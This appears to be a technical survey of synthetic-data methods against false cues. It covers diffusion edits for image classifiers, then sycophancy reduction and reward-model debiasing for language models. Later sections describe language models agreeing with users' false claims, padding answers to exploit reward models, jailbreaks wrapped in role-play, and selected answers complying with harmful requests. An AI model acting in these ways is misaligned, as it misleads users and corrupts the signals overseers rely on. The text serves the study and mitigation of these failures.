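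Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, let people describe the change in words instead. ALIA, from *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023), captions the training images and uses a language model to condense the captions into a list of settings. A diffusion model then edits the real images to match these settings, and a filter discards failed edits. Nobody has to list the backgrounds by hand, but a cue missing from the captions, such as a slight color cast, will probably remain.

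ALIA makes a dataset more varied without targeting particular groups. In *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) generate images for the rare groups directly, an approach known as diffusion-driven balancing. They start with training images that a standard model classifies with very low loss, since most of these belong to the common groups. A segmentation model finds the bird in each image, and Stable Diffusion fills that region with a bird of the other class. A landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest, so the edit flips the label. To describe the new bird, they tune an artificial word until prompts containing it reproduce 20 to 40 real images of its class, chosen mainly from the rare group.

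The standard model then screens the edits. An edit is kept only if the model's probability for the old class has dropped below its average for that class and the new pixels contribute enough to the new label. Without screening, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.3% on Waterbirds and from 85.8% to 81.7% on CelebA. The screening works only if the standard model has learned something about birds, because a model that used only the background would reject every correct edit.

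The table compares the method with DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data and generates no images. The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs. In the training images, cats appear with beds and sofas, while dogs appear with benches and bikes.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
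| Diffusion-driven balancing | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |

The new images clearly helped on MetaShift, but DFR matched them on Waterbirds and beat them on CelebA. The Waterbirds score also depends on how many images are used to learn the artificial word. Worst-group accuracy was 93% with 30 images, but between 89.9% and 90.5%, below DFR, with 10, 20 or 40. When a dataset already has a few dozen rare examples with group labels, generating more may therefore add little beyond balancing.

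### When being synthetic becomes a cue

Generated images often contain small traces of the generator that a network can detect. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) shows how these traces can undermine a balanced dataset. Suppose someone balances the thousand birds by generating 450 waterbirds on land and 450 landbirds on water.

| Group | Real images | Synthetic images | Total |
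|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 0 | 475 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 450 | 475 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 450 | 475 |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 0 | 475 |

In the combined set of 1,900 images, the background and whether an image is synthetic together predict the bird very well. The background alone no longer predicts it, and neither does being synthetic, since half of the synthetic birds belong to each class. Real pictures with water show waterbirds 95% of the time, while synthetic pictures with water always show landbirds. A model can therefore follow the background in real images and reverse it in synthetic ones, and be right on 1,850 of the 1,900 images, or 97.4%. A rule that uses only the bird is right 90% of the time, so standard training favors the new shortcut. All images in deployment are real, so the model would follow the background there and have a worst-group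 accuracy of 0%.

The cue is even simpler if only one group receives synthetic images. If the only generated images are 450 waterbirds on land, every synthetic image is a waterbird, so a model can predict that label just by detecting that an image is synthetic.

A model can still rely on the background when every group gets the same number of generated images. With 225 synthetic images in each of the four groups, the background doesn't predict the label among the synthetic images, but the model can use the background for real images and the bird for synthetic ones. It then classifies 950 real and 810 synthetic images correctly, or 92.6% of the total, which is more than if it used the bird for every image.

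Qraitem and colleagues prove that no set of added images can remove the problem completely. The background still predicts the label among the real images, so the label still depends on the combination of background and source (real or synthetic). The theorem concerns the data and does not imply that every model will use this combination. A model can use it only if it can tell real images from synthetic ones.

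### Training on synthetic images first

As a remedy, Qraitem and colleagues propose first training a network on synthetic images with groups of equal size, then fine-tuning it on the real images. Each stage uses only one source, so distinguishing synthetic images from real ones can't help the network during training.

The test used SpuCo Animals, which has four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The birds appear against land or water, and the dogs appear indoors or outdoors. Stable Diffusion generated the synthetic images from prompts that named the background and the class. The table averages results over several training sets, in which 95% to 99.9% of the images in each class had the usual background for that class.

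| Training data for ResNet-50 | Worst-group accuracy | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Balanced synthetic only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Real, mixed with synthetic images that equalize the groups | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Real, mixed with a balanced synthetic set | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Real first, then balanced synthetic | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Balanced synthetic first, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

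The order matters because the network has to finish training on the kind of image it will be used on. Fine-tuning on biased real data can reintroduce the shortcut, so Qraitem and colleagues also combined their method with group DRO or oversampling in the second stage. This raised worst-group accuracy, averaged over three datasets, by about 3 points from 70.3%. Applying such methods to the mixed datasets helped much more, in one case raising worst-group accuracy from 52.6% to 69.0%, but the results were still worse than those of the two-stage method alone. The methods had to balance twice as many groups there, since each group was split into a real and a synthetic part.

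On a set of celebrity faces where sex predicted smiling, almost half of the improvement from synthetic images came from pretraining on extra faces rather than from balancing them. Worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images, 69.6% after pretraining on synthetic images with the same bias as the real ones, and 82.3% after pretraining on balanced ones.

The evidence that the mixed models used synthetic traces is indirect. Their internal representations of real and synthetic images formed separate clusters, and maps of the pixels that influenced their predictions sometimes highlighted generator errors, such as a dog's paw with three toes. Diffusion-driven balancing also adds synthetic images mainly to rare groups, yet it did well on real test images. Its edits keep most of the original pixels, which may make it harder for a model to use an image's source as a cue. Synthetic traces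 are therefore a risk to test for, but their presence does not mean that synthetic images will fail.

### Edits that change the classifier's answer

All of these methods except ALIA need someone to name the shortcut, or at least to identify some rare examples. Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses the classifier to find the shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a loop with four steps:

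1. A generator edits a training image until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, which can be a person or another model, compares the edit with the original and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If the class has not changed, the edit is a false counterfactual, and it joins the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the loop can start again.

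Suppose a classifier relies on the background. To change its prediction for a duck on a lake to "landbird", the generator may only need to replace the lake with trees. The teacher still labels the bird a waterbird, so the picture enters the training set as a waterbird on land. This requires the teacher to recognize a duck, but not to identify the background as a spurious cue. If the generator had turned the duck into a sparrow, the edit would be a true counterfactual, which the 2026 versions of the method discard.

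Bender and colleagues decide when to stop the loop by measuring the share of edits to validation images that the teacher accepts as true counterfactuals. As this share rises, changing the classifier's answer more often requires changing the real class. They don't use ordinary validation accuracy because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut.

They tested the method on five tasks. In the first four, they planted or strengthened a correlation and used 1,000 images. The fifth uses microscope images of rat ovaries from toxicity tests. Growing follicles are usually larger than primordial ones, but experts tell the two apart by their cell layers. The table gives average group accuracy, which weights all groups equally but can be high even when accuracy on one group is very low. RR-ClArC reduces a model's sensitivity to a known artifact.

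| Task | Shortcut | Before | DFR | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumor in a tissue slide | Hospital | 55.3% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle type | Follicle size | 65.9% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

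Counterfactual distillation had no group labels here, while DFR and RR-ClArC had perfect ones. Counterfactual distillation also kept working when the planted correlation was total, which left the rare groups empty. DFR and RR-ClArC can't run in that setting.

However, the teacher in most of these experiments was an "oracle", a second classifier trained on data without the planted correlation. Someone who had such data could train on it directly. The results therefore show how well the loop works with an excellent teacher, but are weaker evidence of what a pathologist would achieve. A human teacher improved the model on the squares, though less than the oracle did. A teacher that answered at random reduced accuracy to chance, as expected. A more informative control varied images with a diffusion model without using the classifier's answers. It left accuracy unchanged on three of the five tasks,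 so extra variety alone can't explain the gains on those three.

The choice of generator matters as much as the choice of teacher. Three older generators left accuracy on the tissue slides at or below the original 55.3%, while the one Bender and colleagues chose raised it to 78.7%.

### Faster edits and fewer decisions

That generator took about 50 seconds per image. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, replaced the search with a direct calculation and reached up to 64 images per second. A large pretrained vision model turns the picture into a list of numbers. A "dictionary" contains directions in which these numbers can be shifted, each ideally corresponding to one concept, such as hair color. The method shifts the numbers along one direction, and a diffusion model turns the result back into an image.

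*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) extended the work in October. It reports Gain, the share of the gap to 100% accuracy that a correction closes. For example, raising average group accuracy from 80% to 90% is a Gain of 50%.

| Gain | Squares | Blond hair | Tumor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, slow generator | 90.6% | 23.4% | 22.2% |
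| Direct edits | 77.0% | 35.5% | 35.0% |

The slow generator's scores on blond hair and tumors come from one run each, and the direct edits' score on tumors varied by about 10 points between runs, so the lead there is uncertain.

Because every edit follows a known direction, the teacher can judge a direction from one page of before-and-after pictures. On the squares, this worked as well as judging each image individually. On blond hair, it reduced Gain from 32.7% to 20.9% because a direction sometimes changed more than one thing.

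An alternative to training on edited images is to delete the spurious direction from the model's representation. Bender and colleagues tried this with a classifier that takes a pretrained model's features as input. On blond hair, deletion produced a Gain of 22.6%, compared with 70.6% from training on the edits. They explain that a large model stores the same concept in many directions, so deleting one leaves the others, while an edited image changes them all.

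The method can also search for unknown shortcuts by ranking directions by how often an edit changes the real classifier's prediction. For an ImageNet classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, the method ranked a view along rail tracks, a previously unreported shortcut, near the top. One round of correction raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, but this gain reflects very few images, since the original classifier had misclassified only two of the 45 test images with tracks. Many of the edits also rearranged the whole scene instead of only adding rails, which makes it harder to say exactly what the classifier had been using.

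### A planted shortcut in chest X-rays

The Stable Diffusion images of rare groups came from a model trained on a huge outside collection of pictures, but hospitals often have to train a generator on the same biased data as the classifier. In September 2026, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas tested this situation in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, using chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. They selected the training images so that sex predicted pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. At a bias level of 0.95, 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women had the disease. At 0.5, sex and disease were not linked.

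They trained generators on the biased data and made one synthetic image for each real one, with the link between sex and disease reversed. They then trained a classifier on both sets. The table gives its AUC on test images without the planted link. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing yields 50%.

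| Bias level | Real images only | With newly sampled images | With edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.8 | 86.4% | 87.3% | 87.6% |
| 0.9 | 85.1% | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| 0.95 | 81.8% | 83.1% | 84.3% |

At a bias level of 0.95, the planted link between sex and diagnosis lowered performance by 9.6 points, and the best synthetic images recovered 2.5 points. When sex and diagnosis were perfectly linked, AUC was 50.3% with real images alone and at most 51.8% with newly sampled ones. The generator's training data then contained no sick men or healthy women, so it had little basis for separating the signs of disease from those of sex. Mixing real and synthetic images may also have limited the gains, because sex was linked to one diagnosis in the real images and the opposite one in the synthetic images. Qraitem and colleagues warn about this pattern. This experiment can't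 separate the two explanations.

Synthetic images helped more when labels were scarce. With labels for only 1% of the images and no planted link, new samples raised AUC from 78.3% to as much as 87.2%. That improvement can't have come from removing a planted link, but it may have come from what the generator had learned from unlabeled images. New samples tended to beat edits when labels were scarce because they were more varied, but edits looked more realistic and so tended to do better when labels were plentiful.

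Ibrahim and colleagues also compared ways of deciding what else should change with the disease. The table's figures come from a causal model in which age affects the disease and both affect lung volume. Giving a patient the disease in this model reduces lung volume but leaves age unchanged. A second approach used the same associations without causal directions, so adding the disease also tended to make the patient older. This strengthened the existing link between age and disease and reduced the accuracy gap between age groups less than the causal model did. The causal model has an advantage only if its causal directions are correct, and reversing them in a test with colored digits eliminated that advantage.

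### Typical gains in medical imaging

Experiments with planted shortcuts are still less common in medicine than studies that simply add synthetic images to a small dataset. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 such studies in October 2026, including newly sampled images but not edits of existing ones. The table gives the median change compared with training on real images alone.

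| Measure | Median relative change with synthetic images added |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| AUC | +4.0% |
| Recall (share of sick patients found) | +5.3% |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients cleared) | +1.5% |
| Overlap with expert outlines of organs or lesions (Dice) | +1.2% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 4.3% would raise an accuracy of 80% to about 83.4%. Training on synthetic images alone usually did worse than training on real ones, and the median drop in overlap with expert outlines was 10.2%.

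Even these modest gains may be overstated. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues judged only 38% of the studies to be at low risk of bias, and more than 80% did not fully report the sample sizes and variation needed to combine their results statistically. Some also did not clearly separate the generator's data from the test data. About three-quarters of the studies used generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, so newer diffusion models may do better. The medians also describe overall performance rather than performance on rare groups.

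## Synthetic data against false cues in language model fine-tuning and reward models

Most of the models described so far choose among a few labels. When a language model writes free-form answers, some false cues are in the user's question. A sycophantic model, for example, agrees with users whether or not they are right. Other cues, such as length, are in the answers that people compare to produce training data for a reward model.

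### Claims whose truth does not depend on the user

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, gave Google's PaLM models 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked whether they agreed. Among the models trained to follow instructions (instruction-tuned models), all but the smallest rejected nearly every sum. But when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the same models tended to agree. Models also repeated the user's views on political and philosophical questions that have no correct answer. Larger models and instruction-tuned models did this more often. Wei and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuning data may not teach a model to distinguish a user's opinions from a user's instructions.

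Their remedy starts from labeled examples in 17 public datasets. If a dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive, a program can write a true claim (the text is positive) or a false one (the text is not positive). The program then generates a user with a random name, age and university who agrees or disagrees with the claim, and prompts the model for its view. The right response depends only on whether the claim is true. Because the user's opinion is independent of the truth, agreeing with the user is right only half the time.

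Before training, Wei and colleagues asked each model about the claims without giving a user's opinion and discarded the claims it got wrong. A model that doesn't know whether a claim is true can't predict the label from its own knowledge or from the user's opinion, so training on that claim may teach it to answer at random. They mixed the remaining examples with ordinary instruction data in a ratio of 5 to 1 and trained for 1,000 steps, which took between 20 minutes and 6 hours depending on the model.

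Afterwards, the larger models almost always rejected the false sums even when the user agreed with them, although the synthetic data contained no arithmetic. The effect was smaller on questions without a correct answer, where models became 4.7% to 10.0% less likely to repeat the user's view. Without the filter, a model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically on the sums.

The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues think it was mostly guessing about the claims. A model that guesses gets half of true-or-false claims right, so the filter would keep half of the claims it doesn't know. Every sum in the test was false, so a model that always disagreed would score as well as one that ignored the user's opinion.

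Wang (2024) followed up on this method in *Mitigating Sycophancy in Decoder-Only Transformer Architectures* and reported higher accuracy and less sycophancy in an experiment with GPT-4o, but used only 100 true-or-false questions.

### Training for the same answer with and without the cue

Wei and colleagues' method requires claims whose truth is known, but consistency training doesn't, because it trains the model to match its own answer to the same question without the cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

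The first version, bias-augmented consistency training, comes from earlier work and has three steps:

1. The model answers a plain question, such as a multiple-choice question about 2 + 2.
2. A program adds a false cue to the question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong.
3. Fine-tuning trains the model to give its original answer to the question with the cue.

The second version, activation consistency training, works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each piece of text (token). If h is the activation in the model during training and h₀ the activation in the original model, the method minimizes the average of

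‖h(question with cue) − h₀(question without cue)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that the two prompts share. To check that this could work, Irpan and colleagues copied the activations from the plain question into a small Gemma model while it processed the question with the cue. The model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Copying them at only one layer raised the figure to just 65%.

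Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The first version did not lower accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions, and it raised accuracy by about two standard errors on the two largest Gemma models. Training on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of fresh answers from the model itself gave worse results on every model, except for a tie on sycophancy for the smallest. Irpan and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. It worked extremely well on the smallest model but was the worst method on Gemini.

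They applied the same idea to jailbreaks, where a user wraps a harmful request in distracting text such as a role-play. For jailbreaks, training on answers worked better than training on activations.

Unlike in Wei and colleagues' data, the user in the sycophancy data always suggests a wrong answer, so the suggestion still carries information. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. The user's suggestion then matches the training target only 6.7% of the time, compared with 25% if the user picked an option at random. A model could do well in training by learning to avoid whatever the user suggests. The sycophancy test wouldn't reveal this, because its users also suggest only wrong answers. Adding users who suggest the right answer would make the suggestion less informative in training and expose the problem in testing.

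### How length enters a reward model

People can compare two answers more easily than they can write a perfect one, so developers often use a reward model to improve a language model. In the standard form, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives each answer a score r. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

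Training minimizes the average of

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of the comparisons, and a reward model learns nothing except to add a bonus b to the score of the longer answer. Its average loss is

−0.8 · log σ(b) − 0.2 · log σ(−b)

The loss is smallest when b = log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. At that value, the bonus lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.50, and the model predicts 80% of the preferences correctly from the bonus alone.

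Even a weak correlation can matter once a language model is trained to earn high scores from a reward model. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 700,000 comparisons for training, and the preferred answer was longer in only about 60% of them. A reward model that learned this correlation would give the longer answer a bonus of 0.4, which is enough to score it higher whenever two answers are otherwise equal. A language model can therefore raise its reward by padding its answers, an example of reward hacking.

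### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Liu and colleagues look for cues that don't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. An answer to another prompt has these features too, but is useless for this one. Their method, robust reward model training (RRM), gives each prompt its own two answers plus two from each of two other prompts, which makes six answers and 15 pairs.

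| Pair | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers belong to the prompt | 1 | The original preference |
| One answer belongs to the prompt | 8 | That answer wins |
| Neither answer belongs to the prompt | 6 | Tie |

Suppose every prompt has one long and one short answer, and the long one wins 80% of the original comparisons. Four of the eight mixed pairs match a long answer with a short one, and the long answer wins two of them. When the original and mixed pairs are combined, the long answer wins 56% of the long-short comparisons, or 53% if each tie counts as half a win. The method balances bold type and stock phrases in the same way, without anyone having to name them.

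Training on the added pairs penalizes a simple preference for length, but a flexible model can still use length to choose between answers that both fit the prompt. A model that does this, but prefers a fitting answer to one that doesn't fit and calls a tie when neither fits, is right on all 14 new pairs and on 80% of the originals. Similarly, a classifier trained on Qraitem and colleagues' balanced image sets could use the background for real images only.

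The experiments suggest that the method reduces this preference anyway. Liu and colleagues trained a standard reward model from Gemma-2-9B, then used it to screen half of the new pairs, keeping those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million training examples, including the originals. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.

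| RewardBench accuracy | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| RRM | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning got worse because cues like length matter less in mathematics and code, where answers are objectively right or wrong.

They then used the reward models to improve Gemma's answers through best-of-N sampling and DPO. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and picks the one the reward model scores highest. For DPO, the reward model chose the best and worst of five answers to each training prompt. Another model judged the results against answers from GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often Gemma would win if length did not influence that judge. ODIN, an earlier method, gives the reward model separate outputs for length and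 quality.

| Reward model | Use | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Best of 8 | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| RRM | Best of 8 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Standard | Best of 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Standard | DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

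With RRM, the answers were much shorter and won more often, even on the plain win rate. Removing the tied pairs hardly changed the DPO results, so most of the benefit came from the pairs in which a relevant answer beat an irrelevant one.

In a further test, Liu and colleagues planted a cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added the phrase at random to answers in a best-of-N test. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than the standard model did.

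Other researchers have confirmed the average gain. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the method effective. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues retrained RRM on a smaller dataset with three base models and two kinds of reward model. Average RewardBench accuracy rose in all six combinations. Reasoning improved in five of them, so the reasoning loss in the original experiment may have been specific to its data.

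### Rewriting answers to add a bias

A reward model can easily reject an answer to the wrong prompt, so comparing that answer with a relevant one teaches the model little about how a good relevant answer differs from a padded one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) created harder comparisons by adding a chosen bias to a relevant answer. They studied length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

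They first measured the biases. A language model rewrote an answer to add a bias, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions had been through the rewriting model, so any traces it left were less likely to explain a difference in score. For each bias, three people compared the two versions for each of 100 questions. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average.

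The training data may partly explain the biases. When only one of two answers had a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. But the models relied on the biases more than people did. On the edited pairs, the correlation between a bias and the preferred answer averaged +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people.

The remedy has four steps:

1. Find training pairs in which neither answer shows the bias.
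2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the bias.
3. Label the original preferred answer as better than the new version.
4. Fine-tune the existing reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs.

For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary comparisons to keep the data from differing too much from normal use. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

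| Bias | How often the model prefers the biased answer | How often it disagrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

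After training, the models preferred biased answers less often for every bias, but agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected reward models, so it is unclear whether the correction would still work when a language model is trained to produce high-scoring answers.

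### Pairing edits of quality with ties

Crome, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, edits the qualities that make an answer good rather than adding a known bias. For each question, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) names five qualities of a good answer. It then worsens the preferred answer and improves the rejected one, changing one quality at a time. These label-flipping edits teach the reward model which qualities matter, and tied pairs, which need no further editing, teach it to ignore irrelevant differences.

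In one training example, the task is to make a table of two potential causes of global warming. The preferred answer lists greenhouse gases and land use in a table and explains that the gases trap heat. The rejected answer has a similar table without that explanation and ends with a reference to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist. Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the relevant qualities.

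To reduce accuracy, Gemini rewrites the preferred answer so that the gases "make the sky brighter" instead of trapping heat. The table and most of the wording stay the same, and the original is ranked higher. To improve accuracy, Gemini adds to the rejected answer that the gases trap heat and that dark surfaces absorb more sunlight. The new version is ranked above the rejected answer, but it is also longer, so this pair could teach the reward model to score longer answers higher.

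The tied pairs in Crome are meant to keep the reward model from favoring answers just because they are longer. Crome takes the rejected answer and its longer, improved version and attaches both to an unrelated question, such as how to boil an egg. Neither answer helps with that question, so the pair is labeled a tie, and the extra length should not raise the score.

The model also checks each edit. In this example, it approved nine of the ten and turned down one meant to make the rejected answer more concise. Approved edits can still change more than the intended quality. The edit meant to reduce only clarity also made the answer less complete by deleting the explanation of how the gases trap heat.

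Training uses the standard preference loss for the original and edited pairs. For a tied pair with scores r₁ and r₂, it adds

−½ · [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)]

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. If they differ by 2, it rises to 1.13.

The table gives accuracy for reward models that Srivastava and colleagues trained from Gemma-2-9B on about 60,000 comparisons, plus the added pairs. These models take both answers together as input and select one. The first row uses comparisons from the same source as the training data. reWordBench alters prompts and answers in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench because the original was not public.

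| Accuracy | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training source | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Crome's accuracy on the training source gave no reason to choose it, but its average on RewardBench was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's across the six combinations of base model and reward model. The gains came mainly from safety and reasoning. Crome did slightly worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six combinations.

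The tied pairs contributed to the gains, as every version of Crome that included them beat the version that used only quality edits. Attaching pairs to unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, it was better to rewrite the rejected answer in its original style to match the preferred answer's quality, and label the pair a tie.

Some of the improvement may also come from information about accuracy and safety that Gemini's edits add, since RRM uses no outside model to write new answers. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits, accuracy fell to 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. Both figures were still above RRM's, so the use of Gemini can't explain the whole gain. Crome also takes more computation, because it generates about ten edits for every original pair before filtering.

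Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome's effect on a language model's answers through best-of-N sampling, without training the language model. With 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's in 45.5% of cases and RRM's in 22.0%, with the rest tied. Crome's results against the standard reward model were almost the same (44.8% and 21.9%), so RRM had no visible advantage over the standard model in this test. GPT-4 was instructed to judge content over style, which favors a method designed to do the same.

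The answers Crome chose complied with harmful requests 39.4% of the time, compared with 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for the standard model, while refusals of harmless requests were about equally rare with all three. When the reward models had only two answers to choose from, the compliance rate on harmful requests was about 32% for each. Choosing from more answers therefore made the results less safe with every reward model, though the increase was smallest with Crome.

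### When the cue is sometimes a mark of quality

Wei and colleagues' data make the user's opinion uninformative, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues' new pairs train the reward model to penalize a bias, because the biased answer is always the rejected one. People preferred the longer version of an answer in only 33.7% of the comparisons, and the version with more jargon in 20.9%. A model that was indifferent to padding and jargon would not match these preferences, so a penalty is appropriate.

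For structure, by contrast, the reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. After training against structure, their disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The models also preferred sycophantic answers less often than people did even before training, and afterward disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Both increases are within the margin of error, but they are what one would expect from penalizing a feature that the models weren't overvaluing. Comparing the models with people before training would show which biases need a penalty.

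The edits for length add words without adding content, so penalizing them is justified, but a reward model might learn to penalize long answers in general, including those that need the length. ODIN's penalty may be too broad in this way, since it produced the shortest answers in Liu and colleagues' comparison but had a lower plain win rate than the standard model. The judge's bias toward long answers could also explain the lower win rate.

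Crome avoids a fixed penalty by using a language model to identify which qualities matter for each question. In the global warming example, format matters because the user asked for a table, but the same table might be irrelevant to another question. The method depends on the language model identifying the right qualities. If it listed "format" for every question, Crome would teach the bias instead of removing it.

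It is less clear whether correcting one bias changes the others, because Bharadwaj and colleagues did not report how training against a single bias affected the other four. They also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. The preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%. RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9%. These three biases can therefore be reduced together, but the experiment does not show what happens to structure or sycophancy. Side effects on those two are plausible because the edits can overlap. In one published example, the vague answer is also divided into many headed items, so a model trained against vagueness could learn to penalize headings.

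### Changing the loss or the representation instead

Other methods do not change the preference data. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the loss when the distribution of scores differs between, for example, short and long answers. The penalty is meant to produce counterfactual invariance, but someone has to specify the cue. In one experiment, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, then trained a language model with the resulting reward model. For 92.7% of test prompts, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. The penalty reduced this to 62.6% when applied to all answers together, and to 19.8% when applied separately to preferred and rejected answers. On film reviews with a different planted cue, however, the separate penalty lowered average accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the joint penalty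 raised it to 88%.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts. The score depends only on the first part. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the representation is trained to make that predictor fail. Yang and colleagues report better reward models and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy, without anyone having to name these cues.

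However, the training objective doesn't define which features are causal. If longer answers usually win, length predicts preference, so the objective favors keeping length in the part that determines the score. Lin and colleagues' proof that data alone can't identify the stable feature applies here too. Crome's edits add the missing information by specifying which changes make an answer better or worse.

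*HARVE* (2026) uses edited pairs without any further training. It starts with a small set of good answers and matched versions that exploit weaknesses in reward models. From these it estimates the directions in which the model's internal features change. The final layer computes the score by multiplying the features by a list of weights, w. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted changes, removing them gives

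new w = w − U · Uᵀ · w

Changes along those directions then no longer affect the score. On a test of 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 kinds of reward hacking, the method made eight reward models more robust and beat fine-tuning, while preserving their general ability. Bender and colleagues had found the opposite with image classifiers, where training on edited images worked much better than deleting a direction. *HARVE* removes several directions at once, which may account for some of the difference.

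## How general-purpose augmentation helps some classes and hurts others

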